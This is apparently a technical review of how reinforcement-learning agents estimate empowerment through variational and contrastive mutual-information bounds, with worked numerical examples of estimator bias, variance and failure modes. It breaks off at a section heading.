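The number β comes from a limit on the entropy of the source. Without this limit the optimisation can be ill-posed. In Gaussian models, for example, the variance of the source can grow indefinitely. Setting β to 1 leaves the bound unchanged, while an upper limit on the entropy corresponds to a β above 1 and lowers the estimate. With N perfectly distinguishable sequences and a perfect decoder, the procedure returns (ln N)/β, so a β of 2 would halve every value. This scaling preserves the ranking of states, which may be one reason why the method's values in the two-room world correlated perfectly with the exact ones but did not equal them.

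Mohamed and Rezende also show that the procedure reduces to Blahut-Arimoto when the decoder equals the true posterior and β is 1. The best source in step 3 is then the old source multiplied by the exponential of each sequence's Blahut-Arimoto score, which is the Blahut-Arimoto update. The procedure is therefore Blahut-Arimoto with a trained approximation of the posterior in place of the exact one given by Bayes' rule.

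### Fitting the decoder through a learned model

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, use the same bound but generate the outcomes with a dynamics model. The model must be differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in the action would change the predicted state. If the true dynamics are not available in this form, the agent learns a model of them from recorded observations and actions. Training then repeats these steps:

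1. Use the agent's policy to imagine a trajectory in the model.
2. At each state along it, draw one action from the source and predict the next state.
3. Compute ln q(a|s,s′) − ln ω(a|s), a one-sample estimate of the bound at that state.
4. Adjust the decoder and the source to raise these estimates, and adjust the policy to visit states where they are high.

The differentiable model keeps the source from drifting toward random behaviour. When outcomes are fixed records, the gradient of the bound contains no information about how a different action would have changed the outcome, so adjusting the source can improve the bound only by raising the entropy. According to Karl and colleagues, this is why Mohamed and Rezende had to limit the entropy and why they tied the source to the decoder with a squared error. With a differentiable model, the gradient can account for the fact that a slightly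 stronger push would move an object further and make the push easier to identify. Mohamed and Rezende sketched a similar method in an appendix, but they found their model-based versions less efficient.

The drawback is that the decoder now scores imagined outcomes, so the estimate is a lower bound on model empowerment, not true empowerment. The source also searches for actions whose predicted outcomes are easy to recognise, so if the model wrongly predicts a distinctive outcome for some action, the source will tend to find that action.

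An experiment in *β-DVBF* (Das, Karl and colleagues, 2019) may show an error of this kind. It applied the method to a ball rolling in a closed box, using a model learned from camera images taken from the ball's position. The estimates were lower near the walls and corners, as they should be. But when 300 simulated balls followed the resulting policy for 80 steps, they settled into a grid that resembled the pattern painted on the walls, instead of spreading evenly over the middle of the box.

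Das and colleagues suspect that the policy sought positions where an action would change the camera's view the most. The paint does not affect how the ball rolls, so the grid reflects spurious differences in empowerment if only the ball's position counts, though some of them may be real if the view itself counts. The experiment does not separate the model's error from the decoder's.

### Loose bounds can rank states wrongly

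One network usually serves as the decoder for all states and fits some better than others, so the gap varies between states. A gap of the same size everywhere would do little harm, because it would lower every estimate equally.

Suppose a state offers four actions with four distinct outcomes, and the decoder gives the right action a probability of 0.4. If the agent uses the actions equally often, the bound is ln 4 + ln 0.4 = 0.470 nats. Another state offers only two distinct outcomes, but the decoder identifies them perfectly, so its bound is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Both bounds are valid, since the true empowerment values are 1.386 and 0.693 nats, but an agent that chose states by this bound would pick the one with half as many options.

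More generally, if an agent has N distinguishable actions and the decoder gives the right one a probability of q, the bound is ln(Nq). This is the same bound as for Nq actions and a perfect decoder, so the four actions above count as 1.6. On the open grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps from the middle and 21 from a corner. If the agent keeps one action sequence for each cell, the middle scores higher than a perfectly decoded corner only when the decoder's probability in the middle exceeds 21/61, or about 0.34. At 0.3, the middle scores 2.907 nats and the corner 3.045.

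States with more options give the decoder more to learn, so the gap can easily be largest where the agent has the most control. The gap can also be large in unfamiliar states, because the decoder was trained on few examples from them.

More data does not always help, because the decoder's form can also limit its accuracy. In Mohamed and Rezende's formula, each predicted action depends only on the start state, the end state and the previous action. Karl and colleagues use a similar form for longer horizons. Suppose an agent on the open grid ends one cell north and one cell east of its start after three steps. It must have moved north once, moved east once and stayed put once, in one of six orders. If all six are equally likely, each has posterior probability 1/6.

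The decoder can assign the correct probabilities to the first action (1/3) and the second (1/2). But if the second action was east, the decoder no longer has the information to tell whether the first was north or stay, so it must split the probability of the third action between those two. It therefore gives each order a probability of 1/12, half the correct value, which adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats to the gap for that cell. For a cell three steps due north, which only one sequence reaches, the gap can be zero.

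The agent can avoid this loss by choosing its source well. If it always goes north, then east, then stays, the decoder can learn that order perfectly, and the agent loses no control because all six orders end in the same cell. Maximising over the source can therefore close part of the gap, but it can also make the agent abandon actions that matter.

### How a source collapses

For a fixed decoder, the best source gives more probability to the actions that the decoder identifies well. Suppose four actions again have four distinct outcomes, but the decoder has learned only two of them. Given an action's outcome, it assigns the correct action a probability of 1 for the two it has learned and 0.01 for the other two. With β = 1, the best source chooses actions in proportion to these probabilities. The bound is then ln 2.02 = 0.703 nats, although the agent's empowerment is still ln 4 = 1.386 nats.

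The agent now tries each neglected action only about 0.5% of the time, so 1,000 new trials contain about five examples of each. With so little data, the decoder barely improves and the source changes little. Using all four actions equally would fix the shortage, but that source scores −0.916 nats under the current decoder, so the optimisation moves away from it. An entropy limit worsens the shortage, because with β = 2 the source gives each neglected action a weight of 0.01² and the agent tries it about once in 20,000 trials.

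Blahut-Arimoto does not get stuck here. No other action leads to a neglected action's outcome, so Bayes' rule identifies the action with certainty however rarely the agent uses it, and the next update makes all four actions equally likely. A trained decoder has to learn this from examples. It may eventually succeed, because each time it doubles the probability it gives a neglected action, the agent tries that action about twice as often under the updated source. But while the improvement is small and slow, it can be hard to distinguish from convergence.

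### How skills collapse

When the distribution over skill codes is fixed and uniform, the agent cannot abandon a code, but the skills can still stop changing. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, attributed this to pessimistic exploration. In these methods the policy's reward is ln q(z|s′) − ln p(z), the decoder's log probability for the correct code minus the code's log prior probability.

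Suppose there are ten skills. In a familiar place where the decoder gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 + ln 10 = 2.197 nats. If the skill leads to a new room where the decoder gives all ten skills equal probability, the reward falls to ln 0.1 + ln 10 = 0. If the decoder instead favors a wrong skill and gives the correct one a probability of 0.001, the reward is −4.605 nats. The reward could rise to 2.303 nats once the decoder had learned to associate the skill with the new room, but the policy learns to avoid the room before that happens.

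A low reward can mean that several skills really do lead to the same place, in which case the policy should change. It can also mean that the decoder lacks data, in which case the skill should return to the same place. To tell the two apart, Strouse and colleagues train several decoders and reward the policy for their disagreement:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\Big[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(z\,|\,s')\Big] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i H\big[q_i(z\,|\,s')\big]$$

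If one decoder assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and another assigns probability 1 to skill 2, their average prediction is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each decoder's own prediction has zero entropy, so the bonus is 0.693 nats. If both decoders assign probability 0.5 to each skill because the two skills end in the same place, the bonus is zero.

The bonus increased the number of distinguishable skills more effectively than common exploration bonuses, both in a four-room grid and in the 57 games of the Atari suite. The sum of the reward and the bonus is no longer a lower bound on control, so Strouse and colleagues count skills from the decoder's reward alone.

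The disagreement bonus also disappears once any skill has visited a new area often enough, as *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out. If a few skills use up the bonus there first, the others get no bonus for leaving the states they already occupy.

Earlier decoders learned to recognise only the current skills. Levy and colleagues instead give the decoder additional information about the proposed policy, and train it on the outcomes of slightly altered policies before it scores them.

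The experiments also test the method without this extra input to isolate its effect. The table lists the resulting bounds in nats, along with those of Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), an earlier skill-learning method.

| Environment | Decoder given the policy | Same method without it | VIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, coordinates | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Open room, images | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
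| Pushing an object, images | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 |

A bound of 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 distinct skills, and 4.1 nats to about 60. Another earlier method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), had negative average scores in all six environments Levy and colleagues tested. A decoder that guessed uniformly would score zero, so DIAYN's decoders did worse than guessing. Because the scores are lower bounds, DIAYN's skills may have been more diverse than they indicate. The new method's scores are also lower bounds, so its skills were at least as diverse as reported, apart from sampling error.

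The improvement requires the agent to already have a model of how the environment changes. It also requires training a separate decoder and value estimate for every parameter of the skill policy. Levy and colleagues therefore tested the method only in simple environments, with skills lasting seven actions.

### When the estimate is no longer a bound

Looseness and collapse make the estimate too low, but other faults can make it too high. The inequality holds only if the outcomes come from the real channel, the agent picks actions from the source whose entropy appears in the formula, and the decoder's probabilities add up to one. It also applies to an average over all outcomes, which the decoder's training examples may not represent.

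Scoring a decoder on its own training data can break the guarantee that the score is a lower bound. Suppose an agent has two buttons, neither of which affects a screen of random static. After 100 presses, the agent has recorded 100 different patterns, and a large decoder can memorise which button came before each one. Its score on those records approaches ln 2 = 0.693 nats, although the agent has no control. On new patterns, its guesses are right half the time. If it assigns 99% probability to each guess, the score is ln 2 + ½ ln 0.99 + ½ ln 0.01 = −1.614 nats. This score is a valid bound and shows that the decoder has overfitted, but an agent that scores the decoder only on its training data never computes this score.

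#### Stale decoders and missing normalisers

An outdated decoder makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds if the agent scores the decoder on current outcomes. If the outcomes are outdated too, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Suppose two skills used to lead to different rooms, but the policy has changed and both now lead to the left room. As with the two random lamps, a decoder that assigned 90% probability to the correct skill gives an estimate of 0.588 nats on old records and −0.511 on current outcomes, although the true information is now zero. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues guard against this by training their classifier only on a smaller store of recent experience.

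Staleness also undermines the argument that training makes steady progress. Ji and colleagues prove that alternately refitting the decoder and improving the skills never lowers the mutual information from a given starting state. The proof requires the decoder to match the current skills exactly in every round, and they acknowledge that trained networks don't meet this condition. If the mutual information is 1.0 nats but an imperfect decoder gives a bound of 0.6, an update that raises the bound to 0.7 looks like progress even if the mutual information has fallen to 0.7.

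Some skill-learning methods reward the policy with a raw classifier score instead of a log probability. Adding 5 to every score raises the reward by 5 nats without changing any of the classifier's predictions, so the reward measures control only after normalisation. Ji and colleagues omit the normalising term early in training because it discourages exploration, then phase it in so that the final estimate is again intended to be a lower bound.

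Mohamed and Rezende criticised earlier sample-based estimators because the approximations might not be bounds, but the estimate from their own method might not be a bound either. Its normaliser, ψ, is a trained network, and nothing prevents ψ from exceeding the true value while h and the decoder are still changing.

Suppose two buttons do exactly the same thing and the agent has tried them equally often. The decoder correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. But h has not caught up, and still gives the left button 0.9 and the right button 0.1. With β = 1, the value of ψ that best fits the recorded data is the average of ln q − ln h:

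$$\psi = \ln 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1\big) = 0.511 \text{ nats}$$

The agent has no control, so the whole estimate is spurious. If the agent had drawn its actions from h, the same formula would have given −0.368, a valid lower bound. The estimate is too high because it averages over actions from one distribution but subtracts the log probabilities of another. The error disappears if h is flexible enough and has time to converge, but an agent that learns as it acts will use many estimates before then.

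#### Subtracting one predictor's loss from another's

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, train two networks to predict the next observation instead of decoding actions. The first takes only the current observation as input, and the second also takes the action. The reward is the first network's loss minus the second's. If knowing the action makes the next observation much easier to predict, the agent presumably has control.

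With ordinary log losses, each network's average loss is the true remaining uncertainty plus an excess due to imperfect training. If the excess is ε₀ without the action and ε₁ with it, then on average

$$L_0 - L_1 = I(A;S'\,|\,S) + \varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_1$$

Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information. If actions do nothing, and the loss exceeds the entropy by 0.5 nats without the action as input and by 0.1 nats with it, the estimate is 0.4 nats instead of zero. If those two errors are swapped, an agent with 0.4 nats of control appears to have none. By contrast, a mismatch between the two models in Kobayashi's method can only raise the estimate.

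Massari and colleagues explicitly assume that the difference between the losses approximates the difference between the ideal values, which they say should hold when both losses are about equally far from their ideal values. Their actual losses are more complicated, because each network compresses its input into a code and is penalized for the information the code keeps. Under their assumptions, the reward reduces to a multiple of the information that the code keeps about the action. The code could store the action without the network using it to predict anything, so they also assume that the code's capacity is small enough to exclude irrelevant details.

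They tested the reward in three small grid worlds, with ten runs in each, where the agent receives an external reward only when it completes the task. In a world of three connected rooms, their agent solved the task after 670,000 frames on average. A standard agent without the extra reward averaged 6.7 million frames, with failed runs counted as 10 million. Their agent was also faster in a corridor with a locked door (210,000 frames versus 250,000), but not significantly faster in a third world with a key and a door.

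These results show that the reward can help an agent explore. They are weaker evidence that it measures control, because the two excesses are most likely to differ where both networks have little training. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from an accidental novelty bonus. Massari and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe the reward as inspired by empowerment.

### The pendulum and the ball in a box

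Two studies have compared variational estimates with reference maps of empowerment in simple continuous worlds. One world is a box with a ball moving around in it, where empowerment is highest when the ball is in the centre, away from the walls. The other is a pendulum, where empowerment is highest when the pendulum is upright.

Zhao and colleagues compared their latent Gaussian-channel method with four others: Mohamed and Rezende's method, Karl and colleagues' method, and two skill-learning methods. For the ball, all five correctly gave high values in the middle and low values near the walls. For the pendulum, Karl and colleagues' method produced a map similar to the reference, but Mohamed and Rezende's did not.

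A roughly correct map of empowerment was not always enough to control the pendulum. Zhao and colleagues trained policies on estimates from two variational methods and from their own. All three methods produced policies that brought the ball to the middle of the box, but only their own method's policies consistently held the pendulum upright. Their method's average estimate also varied less across ten random seeds, although low variation does not show that an estimate is accurate.

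The reference map for the pendulum somewhat favours Zhao and colleagues' method. They calculated the map by approximating the pendulum's motion over three steps as linear in the actions, with added Gaussian noise, which is the form their method assumes. The comparison is still informative because an agent needs to recognise the upright position whatever the exact reference values are.

In October 2026, Ji and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with their own implementations. The latent Gaussian-channel method again found the upright pendulum and the centre of the box. Mohamed and Rezende's method again missed the upright pendulum, and this time also missed the centre of the box. Each map came from a single random seed, so the study doesn't show how often that method fails.

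The results for the ball conflict. Mohamed and Rezende's method worked in Zhao and colleagues' version of the box, and it found the centre of a room on a grid in the original paper. Mohamed and Rezende never released their code, so Ji and colleagues had to work from the published description. For their larger tasks, they adapted the source and decoder to continuous actions. Success may depend on such implementation choices as much as on the bound.

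Neither study measured the gap, so it is unclear which fault caused the failures. A plausible explanation for the pendulum is that an untrained policy rarely keeps it upright, so the decoder has the least experience where empowerment is highest. That would not easily explain a failure in the middle of a box. In their larger tasks, Ji and colleagues traced part of the problem to unstable updates of the source distribution, which depend on the learned decoder and degraded the data the agent collected afterwards.

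## How sampling noise and sample limits distort the estimate

A decoder has to give every action or skill a probability, and these have to add up to one. This is hard when actions are continuous or very numerous. Another family of estimators trains a network, called a critic, that only scores pairs of actions and outcomes. A matched pair is an action and the outcome it produced. A mismatched pair is an action and an outcome that an independently chosen action produced from the same state. If the critic can distinguish matched from mismatched pairs, the outcomes must depend on the actions. The method needs only samples, but with too few, its estimate can be far too low, far too high or highly unstable.

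### Scoring matched and mismatched pairs

The critic estimates the ratio r(a,s′) = p(s′|s,a)/p(s′|s), which is how many times more common a pair is among matched pairs than among mismatched ones. The mutual information is the average of ln r over matched pairs. If an agent uses five actions equally often and each always leads to a different outcome, r is 5 for an action paired with its own outcome and 0 for any other pair, so the mutual information is ln 5.

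Call the critic's score T(a,s′). Three well-known formulas turn it into a lower bound on the information:

$$I_{\text{DV}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

$$I_{\text{NWJ}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T-1}\big]$$

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{T(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(a_i,s'_j)}}\right]$$

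MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound with a neural network as its critic. A second bound is named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. A third, InfoNCE, takes K matched action-outcome pairs and measures how well the critic can match each action to its outcome.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues derived all three from the Barber-Agakov bound in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). They start with a decoder that multiplies each action's source probability by e^T and divides by a normaliser Z(s′), the average of e^T over actions. The bound then becomes E[T] − E[ln Z(s′)]. With many actions, Z takes too much computation to find exactly, and the formulas differ mainly in how they avoid computing it exactly.

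### An agent that rewards itself with a MINE estimate

*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) used MINE to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. A fixed random network compresses four consecutive frames into a code of 64 numbers. A forward model learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action, while a critic learns to separate matched from mismatched pairs. The agent adds the resulting empowerment estimate to the game's reward. All the trained networks use batches of 64. Kumar's agent consistently left the first room and collected rewards, whereas the same learner without the empowerment reward never scored.

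The forward model supplies mismatched outcomes from the same starting state, because the agent can rarely return to that state to collect them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that if outcomes are instead shuffled within a batch, the result is no longer an estimate of empowerment. Suppose an agent may start in any of ten rooms, and its buttons do nothing. After shuffling, most mismatched pairs combine a start in one room with an outcome in another, so a critic that sees the starting state can easily spot them. The estimate approaches ln 10 = 2.303 nats, although the agent has no control.

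Kumar's solution avoids this error but introduces another. If the matched outcomes are real and the mismatched ones imagined, the critic can also tell them apart by the forward model's mistakes. With unlimited data, the estimate then approaches the true information plus the divergence between the real and the imagined average outcome. As with Kobayashi's two predictors, this divergence can only raise the estimate.

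Kumar also measures the information under the agent's current policy instead of searching for the action distribution that maximizes it. The game has 18 actions, so one-step empowerment can be as high as ln 18 = 2.890 nats. But if the policy picks one action 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other 17, the entropy of its actions is only 0.608 nats, and the information cannot exceed that. The reward can therefore fall as the policy favours one action more strongly, even if the agent's options stay the same.

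### Averages that depend on rare samples

The Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ formulas both contain an average of exponentials over mismatched pairs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed how unreliable that average is. Even if the critic is perfect, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n mismatched pairs satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat I_{\text{NWJ}}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

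With n = 1,000 mismatched pairs, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 0.38 nats when the true information is 5 nats, and at least 4.7 nats when it is 10. Lowering the 4.7-nat bound to 0.38 would take about 150,000 mismatched pairs. Adding matched pairs does not lower this bound.

Over mismatched pairs, r averages exactly 1, so its variance is E[r²] − 1. Weighting by r turns an average over mismatched pairs into an average over matched ones, so E[r²] equals the average of r over matched pairs. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least e^I, because I is the average of ln r over matched pairs. Dividing the variance of r by n gives the variance of the sample average, which is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n.

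The variance comes from rare coincidences among the mismatched pairs. Suppose 22,026 action sequences have 22,026 distinct outcomes, so the information is 10 nats. On average, one mismatched pair in 22,026 fits together by chance and has a ratio of 22,026, while all the others have a ratio of zero. A batch of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing no such pair, in which case the NWJ estimate is 11 nats. One such pair raises the batch's average ratio to 22 and lowers the estimate to −11 nats. The estimates average to the correct 10 nats over many batches, but no single batch gives a value near 10.

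For MINE, Song and Ermon prove the same growth only in the limit of large n. They reduce the variance by clipping e^T between e^−τ and e^τ before averaging. On their benchmark of correlated Gaussians, the variance was almost two orders of magnitude lower than NWJ's, with similar bias. But clipping also changes the value the estimate converges to, so it is no longer a lower bound. With τ = 5 in the example above, the clipped average is about 0.0135 instead of 1, and the estimate would be 14.3 nats even with unlimited samples.

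Sreekar, Tiwari and Namboodiri (2020), in *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information*, also blame the critic's flexibility. Their guarantees for the sampling error loosen exponentially as the critic's output range widens. Restricting the critic to a smoother class of functions reduced the variance of four estimators in their tests. But a critic needs a wide range to represent strong control, because its score for a matched pair should average about 10 when the mutual information is 10 nats.

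### Why a MINE estimate is not a bound

The Donsker-Varadhan formula is a lower bound on mutual information when its averages are exact. MINE replaces them with averages over a batch, and Poole and colleagues point out that the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A poor critic lowers the estimate, while sampling raises it because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, below the logarithm of the true average, so the formula subtracts too little.

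Suppose there are 1,000 sequences with distinct outcomes, so the true value is 6.908 nats. The critic gives a score of 10 to pairs that fit and 0 to pairs that don't. With exact averages, the bound is 6.863 nats, which is valid and nearly tight. But in a batch of 64 mismatched pairs, there is a 94% chance that none fits by coincidence, and MINE then returns 10 nats. If exactly one pair fits, it returns 4.156 nats. The average over batches is about 9.6 nats, well above the true value. If the critic gave every pair the same score, MINE would return zero.

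Training can make this worse. In most batches, raising the score of fitting pairs from 10 to 11 raises the estimate by one nat, because the batch contains no mismatched pair that would offset the increase. Poole and colleagues show that using the same critic in a related formula gives a valid lower bound on average, but with the high variance of NWJ. They also assume unlimited fresh data. An agent that reuses limited experience can overfit its critic, which adds to the upward error.

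Kumar describes MINE as strongly consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true value as the number of samples grows without limit. This property doesn't bound the error at a batch size of 64. The original MINE paper also claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof. The proof applied an inequality for bounded variables to the critic's score, but the quantity being averaged was the exponential of that score.

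### The ceiling of InfoNCE

InfoNCE is much steadier because the score in the numerator also appears in the denominator. The denominator is at least 1/K times the numerator, so with any critic, the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K.

For K = 1,024, the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln K = 6.93 nats. With five actions and ten deterministic steps, true empowerment can be as high as 10 ln 5 = 16.1 nats, if every action sequence leads to a different outcome. The ceiling therefore removes most of the difference between highly empowered states. Suppose one state offers 2,000 distinct outcomes (7.60 nats) and another offers 100,000 (11.51 nats). Even with a perfect critic, InfoNCE gives on average 6.61 and 6.92 nats. The difference shrinks from 3.91 nats to 0.31, which is small enough that an imperfect critic could rank the two states in the wrong order.

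The ceiling does not always matter. On the open grid, most sequences share their endpoint with others, so ten steps reach only 221 cells, or 5.40 nats. Kumar's agent, with at most 2.890 nats, would also have stayed below the ceiling of ln 64 = 4.16 nats for its batch size.

Raising the ceiling to 16.1 nats would take nearly ten million outcomes from the same starting state. A critic that takes the action and outcome together has to score K² pairs, which is already about a million for K = 1,024. A critic that computes one code for each action and one for each outcome, then multiplies them, needs only 2K passes through a network. Poole and colleagues also note that the best critic does not depend on K, so an agent can train on small batches and use a large one only when it needs an estimate.

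"On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information" interpolates between the NWJ and InfoNCE estimators with a parameter α, which raises the ceiling on the estimate from ln K to ln(K/α), where K is the batch size. For K = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 4.16 to 8.76 nats, but the estimate varies more. None of the estimators tested in the paper had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

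### What no method can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos ask whether a cleverer formula could escape these problems. Their theorem concerns any procedure B that turns N samples of a pair of variables into a number and comes with a guarantee: for every possible distribution of the pair, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution whatever and N ≥ 50 independent samples, with probability at least 0.96,

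$$B \;\leq\; 2\ln N + 5$$

The proof uses outcomes too rare to repeat in the sample. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 1,000 different outcomes. The world might have a trillion equally likely outcomes, with an entropy of 27.6 nats, or only 68 million, with an entropy of 18.0. In either world, 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no repeats, so we can't tell from them which world they came from. A procedure that must not overstate the smaller world's entropy therefore can't return more than 18.0 nats in the larger one.

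For an arbitrary distribution, McAllester and Stratos build the smaller world by keeping the most common outcomes, a number proportional to N², and spreading the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of others. The entropy of this smaller world is at most 2 ln N plus a constant. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so the limit also applies to mutual information. They extend it to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

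For short horizons this limit is loose. With 1,000 samples it allows 18.8 nats, more than the 16.1 nats achievable in ten steps with five available actions at each step. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out certifying 16.1 nats from 1,000 samples, but it doesn't show that any procedure can do so. A guaranteed bound of 100 nats would need about 4 × 10^20 samples, which is impossible in practice.

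The theorem leaves room for methods that assume something about the distribution and for estimates that come with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose one of the latter. They fit one model that predicts a variable alone and another that predicts it from its partner, and subtract the second model's loss from the first's. Like the similar reward of Massari and colleagues, the result is not a bound, but it can reach large values. In a test with pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables and 128 samples per training step, the estimates in nats were:

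| True information | Donsker-Varadhan | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each method's settings to bring its final estimate close to the known answer. They also describe the Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ estimates as highly unstable at large values. The subtraction did just as well with logistic models, even though the data did not follow a logistic distribution. However, both model families treat the 128 coordinates separately, which matches the structure of this data but will seldom match that of an agent's outcomes.

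### How accurate estimators are now

Most current estimators work when there is little information to measure. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (Hashmani, Pettee and colleagues, 2025) generated pairs of realistic images that shared a known amount of information, between 0.03 and 1.39 nats. With 10,000 pairs per dataset, all eight estimators followed the true values closely, with typical errors between 0.09 and 0.30 nats. Estimators with errors this size can distinguish the corner of the grid from the middle, which differ by half a nat, but can't distinguish weak control from none.

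Errors grow when the true values cover a wider range. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) tested true values from 0 to 10. With one-dimensional variables and 10,000 samples, the average error was about 1.1 for InfoNCE and 1.4 for MINE. The errors hardly changed with 1,000 samples, but rose to roughly 2 to 3 with 100. Larger networks also made little difference. More samples of the same kind therefore do not fix the failure at high mutual information.

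No method did best in every case in the benchmark. Methods based on distances between neighbouring samples did better than the critics in low dimensions and took far less computation, but they needed too much for raw images. Diffusion models, which learn the distributions, performed best with high information and many dimensions. They also needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little, which would make an agent's empowerment look higher than it is.

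Two other recent methods try to improve the critics. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE and tests the result on Gaussian data, images and text with 2 to 10 bits (1.4 to 6.9 nats) of information. The tests used a batch size of 64, which limits ordinary InfoNCE estimates to 6 bits. The modified version followed the true values more closely than the alternatives in all three domains. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) introduces critics that reduce both bias and variance when information is high. It adds an early-stopping rule, a check for bias on subsets of the data, and confidence intervals, which few estimators provide.

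These benchmarks all measure the information in one fixed distribution, with hundreds or thousands of pairs to learn from. An agent needs an estimate for each starting state, using the best source in that state, and usually has far less data per state. Garg and colleagues ran the closest test on empowerment itself, comparing maps of estimated empowerment for a maze and for a four-legged robot with a ball. A contrastive estimator captured the coarse pattern but was noisy, and a Donsker-Varadhan estimator was "virtually unbounded". A third method, which learns skills and their outcomes together, returned its maximum, the logarithm of the number of skills, almost everywhere. Garg and colleagues had adapted all three methods to fixed datasets, which the methods were not designed for, and judged the maps by eye because the true values are unknown.

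### Bounds from a model with a computable density

An agent with a forward model may not need a critic. If the model can calculate the density p(s′|s,a), as a Gaussian process can, the agent already knows the best InfoNCE critic, which is the logarithm of that density. Poole and colleagues use this to bound the information from both sides. The agent draws K actions from a fixed source and one imagined outcome for each:

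$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_i \ln\frac{p(s'_i|s,a_i)}{\frac1K\sum_{j}p(s'_i|s,a_j)}\right] \;\leq\; I(A;S'\,|\,s) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_i \ln\frac{p(s'_i|s,a_i)}{\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p(s'_i|s,a_j)}\right]$$

The lower and upper bounds differ only in whether the denominator includes the action that produced the outcome. For the two buttons that each light their own lamp 75% of the time, the information is 0.131 nats. With K = 2 imagined outcomes per batch, the bounds are 0.065 and 0.275. With K = 10, they are 0.118 and 0.145, which narrows the value to within 0.03 nats if the agent averages over many batches.

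The bounds are less useful when the information is well above ln K. The lower bound is a form of InfoNCE, so it cannot exceed ln K, while the upper bound can become very large and erratic. McAllester and Stratos prove that a method that can only sample the mismatched pairs cannot guarantee more than ln N nats, even if it knows the distribution of matched pairs exactly. A wide interval does at least show that the estimate is poor, unlike a single number from MINE.

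Both bounds are also on the mutual information for the chosen source, which can be well below capacity. In the earlier example with 100 actions, the bounds for a uniform source converge to 0.056 nats, while the capacity is 0.693 nats. A lower bound for any source is also a lower bound on model empowerment. For an upper bound, the agent can use the highest action score in Blahut-Arimoto, but if the scores are noisy, the highest is probably too high.

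With enough samples and a good source, this approach removes most of the estimator error but none of the model error, because every outcome and density comes from the model. In the earlier example of the randomly lit lamps, both bounds would converge on the model's false value of 0.693 nats. The method doesn't work with many video world models, because they generate samples without giving their densities.

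### A bicycle that fell from one side

Jung and colleagues have only 125 action sequences, so they can calculate the denominator exactly. They sample only outcomes, and the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, without the exponential growth that affects NWJ. This milder noise still changed how one of their agents behaved.

The agent rode a simulated bicycle that falls over unless the rider keeps correcting it. The agent knew the dynamics, so there was no model error. At each step it estimated the empowerment of the five states its actions would lead to, using 200 samples for each action sequence, and chose the action with the highest estimate. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at various leaning angles and tipping speeds, and counted a run as successful if the bicycle was still going after 20 seconds.

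In two of the starts, the bicycle was upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second, in opposite directions. The agent's available actions were also symmetric, so exact empowerment values would have given mirror-image rides. Instead, the agent kept the bicycle from falling in one ride but not in the other.

Jung and colleagues traced the failure to the Monte Carlo approximation. When they repeated the experiment with more samples, the agent balanced the bicycle from both starting states. Both states were close to the point after which no action can prevent a fall, so the agent had little time to recover from a badly ranked action.

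## What happens when an agent maximises the estimate

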